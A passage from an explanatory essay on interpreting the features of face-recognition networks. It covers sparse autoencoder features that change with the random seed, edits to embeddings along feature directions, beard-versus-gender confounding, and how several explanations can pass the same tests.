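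| Large forehead | 16.9% |

People agreed best on things that are either plainly present or absent. They agreed poorly on facial measurements, the kind of property in Churchland's box, though the only clear example is a large forehead.

Even for the well-named features, the photographs that activate them most show a narrow sample of people. The top 256 photographs for "older men, beards" showed only 65 people, and one man appeared in 77 of the photographs. For the bindi feature, one person appeared in 92 of the top 256. Such features may partly respond to the looks of a few individuals.

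### Different random seeds, different features

If sparsity singled out the network's real features, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and matched the features of one with those of the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it and its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in the weights that detect the feature and in the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

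Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Those with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the features without partners were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description accurately predicted when it was active, but its counterpart under another seed responded to fragments of words. So a feature can have a clear and accurate name and still be only one of several ways to divide up the space.

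Overlap fell with more features and rose with longer training. It was lower for TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations, than for those that penalise the sum of the activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful decomposition but not a complete list of what the model uses.

We can't assume the 30 per cent figure holds for faces, where the embeddings are smaller and the subject is narrower. But there is reason for concern, because *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) used a close relative of the TopK design on four face-recognition networks and did not compare seeds. Rot and colleagues found many of the same concepts in two networks trained on different photographs, which is mildly reassuring. But they had selected those features because they could name them, so the overlap is little evidence about the other features.

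### Moving and removing directions

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features as hypotheses to test by controlled intervention. The simplest intervention on a face embedding is to move it along a feature's direction d and scale the result back to length one:

x′ = (x + αd) / |x + αd|

where d has length one and α sets the size of the move. If d really is "bald", a face drawn from x′ should have less hair but still show the same person.

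Todorov and colleagues looked for a "bald" feature in each network. They used CLIP, a model of pictures and captions, to pick out photographs matching phrases such as "bald person" or "thick hair", then compared how often each feature was active in the two groups. They moved 100 embeddings along the "bald" feature by α = 0.4 and generated faces from them. CLIP's baldness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the network. They used different phrases to find the feature and to score the result. For four other concepts, a second, independently trained image generator showed changes in the same direction.

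The score measures only the target concept, so a direction for baldness that also made faces older and more masculine could score just as well. Bald people in photographs tend to be older men, and an image generator learns that association too.

The team then checked whether the edited embeddings still matched the right person. They moved one embedding in each pair by α = 1 along each feature's direction in turn, and set the match threshold to allow one false match in 100. Even the worst direction raised the share of missed matches only from 0.23 to 0.73 per cent.

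This is not strong evidence that the features leave identity alone, because the geometry makes the same result likely for almost any direction. Suppose the embeddings of two photographs of a person have a cosine of 0.7, and d is at right angles to both. Moving one embedding by α = 1 reduces the cosine to 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. Rot and colleagues put the recognition thresholds of AdaFace and SwinFace at only 0.25 and 0.2, so the pair would still match.

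Removing a direction is more informative about what the matching program uses. One subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along d:

x′ = x − (x·d)d

The squared distance between two faces then falls by the square of their difference along d. Suppose d is a beard direction, the threshold is a squared distance of 0.5, and nobody rescales the embeddings afterwards.

| Pair of photographs | Difference along d | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
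|---|---|---|---|
| One man, with and without a beard | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Two different men | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Before the removal, the program wrongly rejects the first pair and correctly rejects the second. Afterwards, it accepts both. If the label is right, removing the direction should help the program recognize people who have shaved, but also create false matches between men it had distinguished by their beards. Removing a random direction should do neither to the same extent.

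Even if removing d changes nothing, the network may still use beards, because other directions can carry the same information. Privacy researchers face this problem when they try to remove age or gender from stored embeddings. Neither intervention depends on the unit axes. To defend a label for the seventh coordinate, one would have to use its axis as d and show that it works better than randomly rotated axes.

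### Editing the photograph

Researchers can also change the person's appearance instead of the embedding. If the seventh coordinate represents nose width, widening the nose in a photograph should raise it steadily, and changing the hair, age or lighting should not affect it. A match that depends on nose width should also become weaker as the nose widens. This test doesn't require assumptions about which directions matter, so its results can contradict a label from a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

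It is difficult to change only one attribute of a face. Leroy and colleagues note that a single edit can alter several at once, such as age and hair colour. They also found that retraining networks to disregard age or brightness could improve performance on hair colour. An edit may also leave traces, such as a smudge where the beard was. Editing something irrelevant by the same amount would help to check for that.

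### When beards and gender go together

Suppose a training collection has 10,000 photographs: 5,000 of women without beards, 4,900 of bearded men and 100 of clean-shaven men. One hidden unit is active for the bearded men and silent for the women. Its activation on the four possible kinds of face depends on what it responds to:

| Face | "Beard" | "Male" | "Man with a beard" | Half beard, half male |
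|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearded man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman without a beard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean-shaven man | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Woman with a false beard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

All four descriptions agree on 99 per cent of the photographs. A probe for beards and a probe for gender would both succeed, and the photographs that produce the strongest activation would all show bearded men.

Regression has the same problem. If the activation is u × beard + v × male + noise, the bearded men and the women determine the sum u + v precisely, but only the 100 clean-shaven men help to separate u from v. Without them, any u and v with the same sum would fit equally well. Even with them, beard and gender have a correlation of 0.98, which makes the variance of the estimates of u and v about 25 times larger than if the two traits were uncorrelated.

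Sparsity does not solve the problem of finding meaningful axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, training to reconstruct the activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. A single "bearded man" feature is also sparser than separate "beard" and "male" features, because it needs one active unit instead of two.

Photographs of clean-shaven men rule out the label "beard" if the unit responds to them and "male" if it doesn't. In the second case, the label could still be either "beard" or "man with a beard", and telling these apart requires an image of a woman with a false beard. An image generator trained on the same collection might be unable to produce that image, because it would have learned to associate beards with men's faces.

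Rot and colleagues edited the beards out of 16 photographs, and the average activation of their "older men, beards" feature fell from 1.67 to 0.00. The faces were still those of older men, so "older men" cannot be the right label. The 256 photographs that activated the feature least included some bearded men who were not old, which counts against "beard" too.

The label "older man with a beard" fits all the evidence so far, but "grey beard" fits it too if most of the older men's beards were grey and the younger men's were not. Shaving the men doesn't help us choose between the labels, because it also removes the grey hair. A better test is to change the colour of the grey beards in the photographs. If the feature stayed active, "grey beard" would be wrong. If it became inactive, the men's age would no longer be needed to explain it.

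### Several explanations that pass the same tests

In the beard example, we could always use another photograph to decide between the labels. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation passes the standard tests. They distinguish two ways of explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret it. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm, search the activations for a place where the network might carry it out, and check that changing the activations has the effects the algorithm predicts.

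Neither method gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal test on one network, and a single algorithm could pass it in more than one part of the activation space.

Some of these results matter less than others. Suppose two hidden units respond to beards in exactly the same way, and the network reports a beard if either is active. Each unit alone reproduces the behaviour, so there are two circuits, but the explanation of what the network detects is the same for both. Two algorithms that both pass are a more serious problem, because they are conflicting explanations of how the network reaches its answer. "Beard" and "male" conflict in this way because they predict different responses to a clean-shaven man.

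One response is to require several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation, as in a framework that Méloux and colleagues point to. For a face unit, a label might have to predict the unit's response to new people, still hold after edits to the photograph, and correctly predict which matches fail when someone removes the unit's direction. An explanation that passes one test by luck will often fail another, but more than one explanation may still pass them all.

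Paulo and Belrose's view of sparse features suggests another response: stop looking for a unique description and ask whether a description is useful. A company that wants its system to recognise men after they shave needs a direction whose removal has this effect, but it doesn't have to settle whether "beard" is the only correct name for that direction. This works as long as the new photographs resemble those used in the tests. If the direction actually tracks grey beards, removing it will not help the system recognise a young man who has shaved.

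*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is more optimistic, though it isn't a direct reply. It holds that a network's internal structure contains real explanations of its behaviour, which researchers can look for and test, and it requires any proposed explanation to be causal and falsifiable. It also explicitly conjectures that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. Under the falsifiability requirement, researchers can reject labels that make wrong predictions, such as "older men" for the feature that stopped activating when the beards disappeared. To choose between "older man with a beard" and "grey beard", they still need to test a photograph for which the two labels predict different results.
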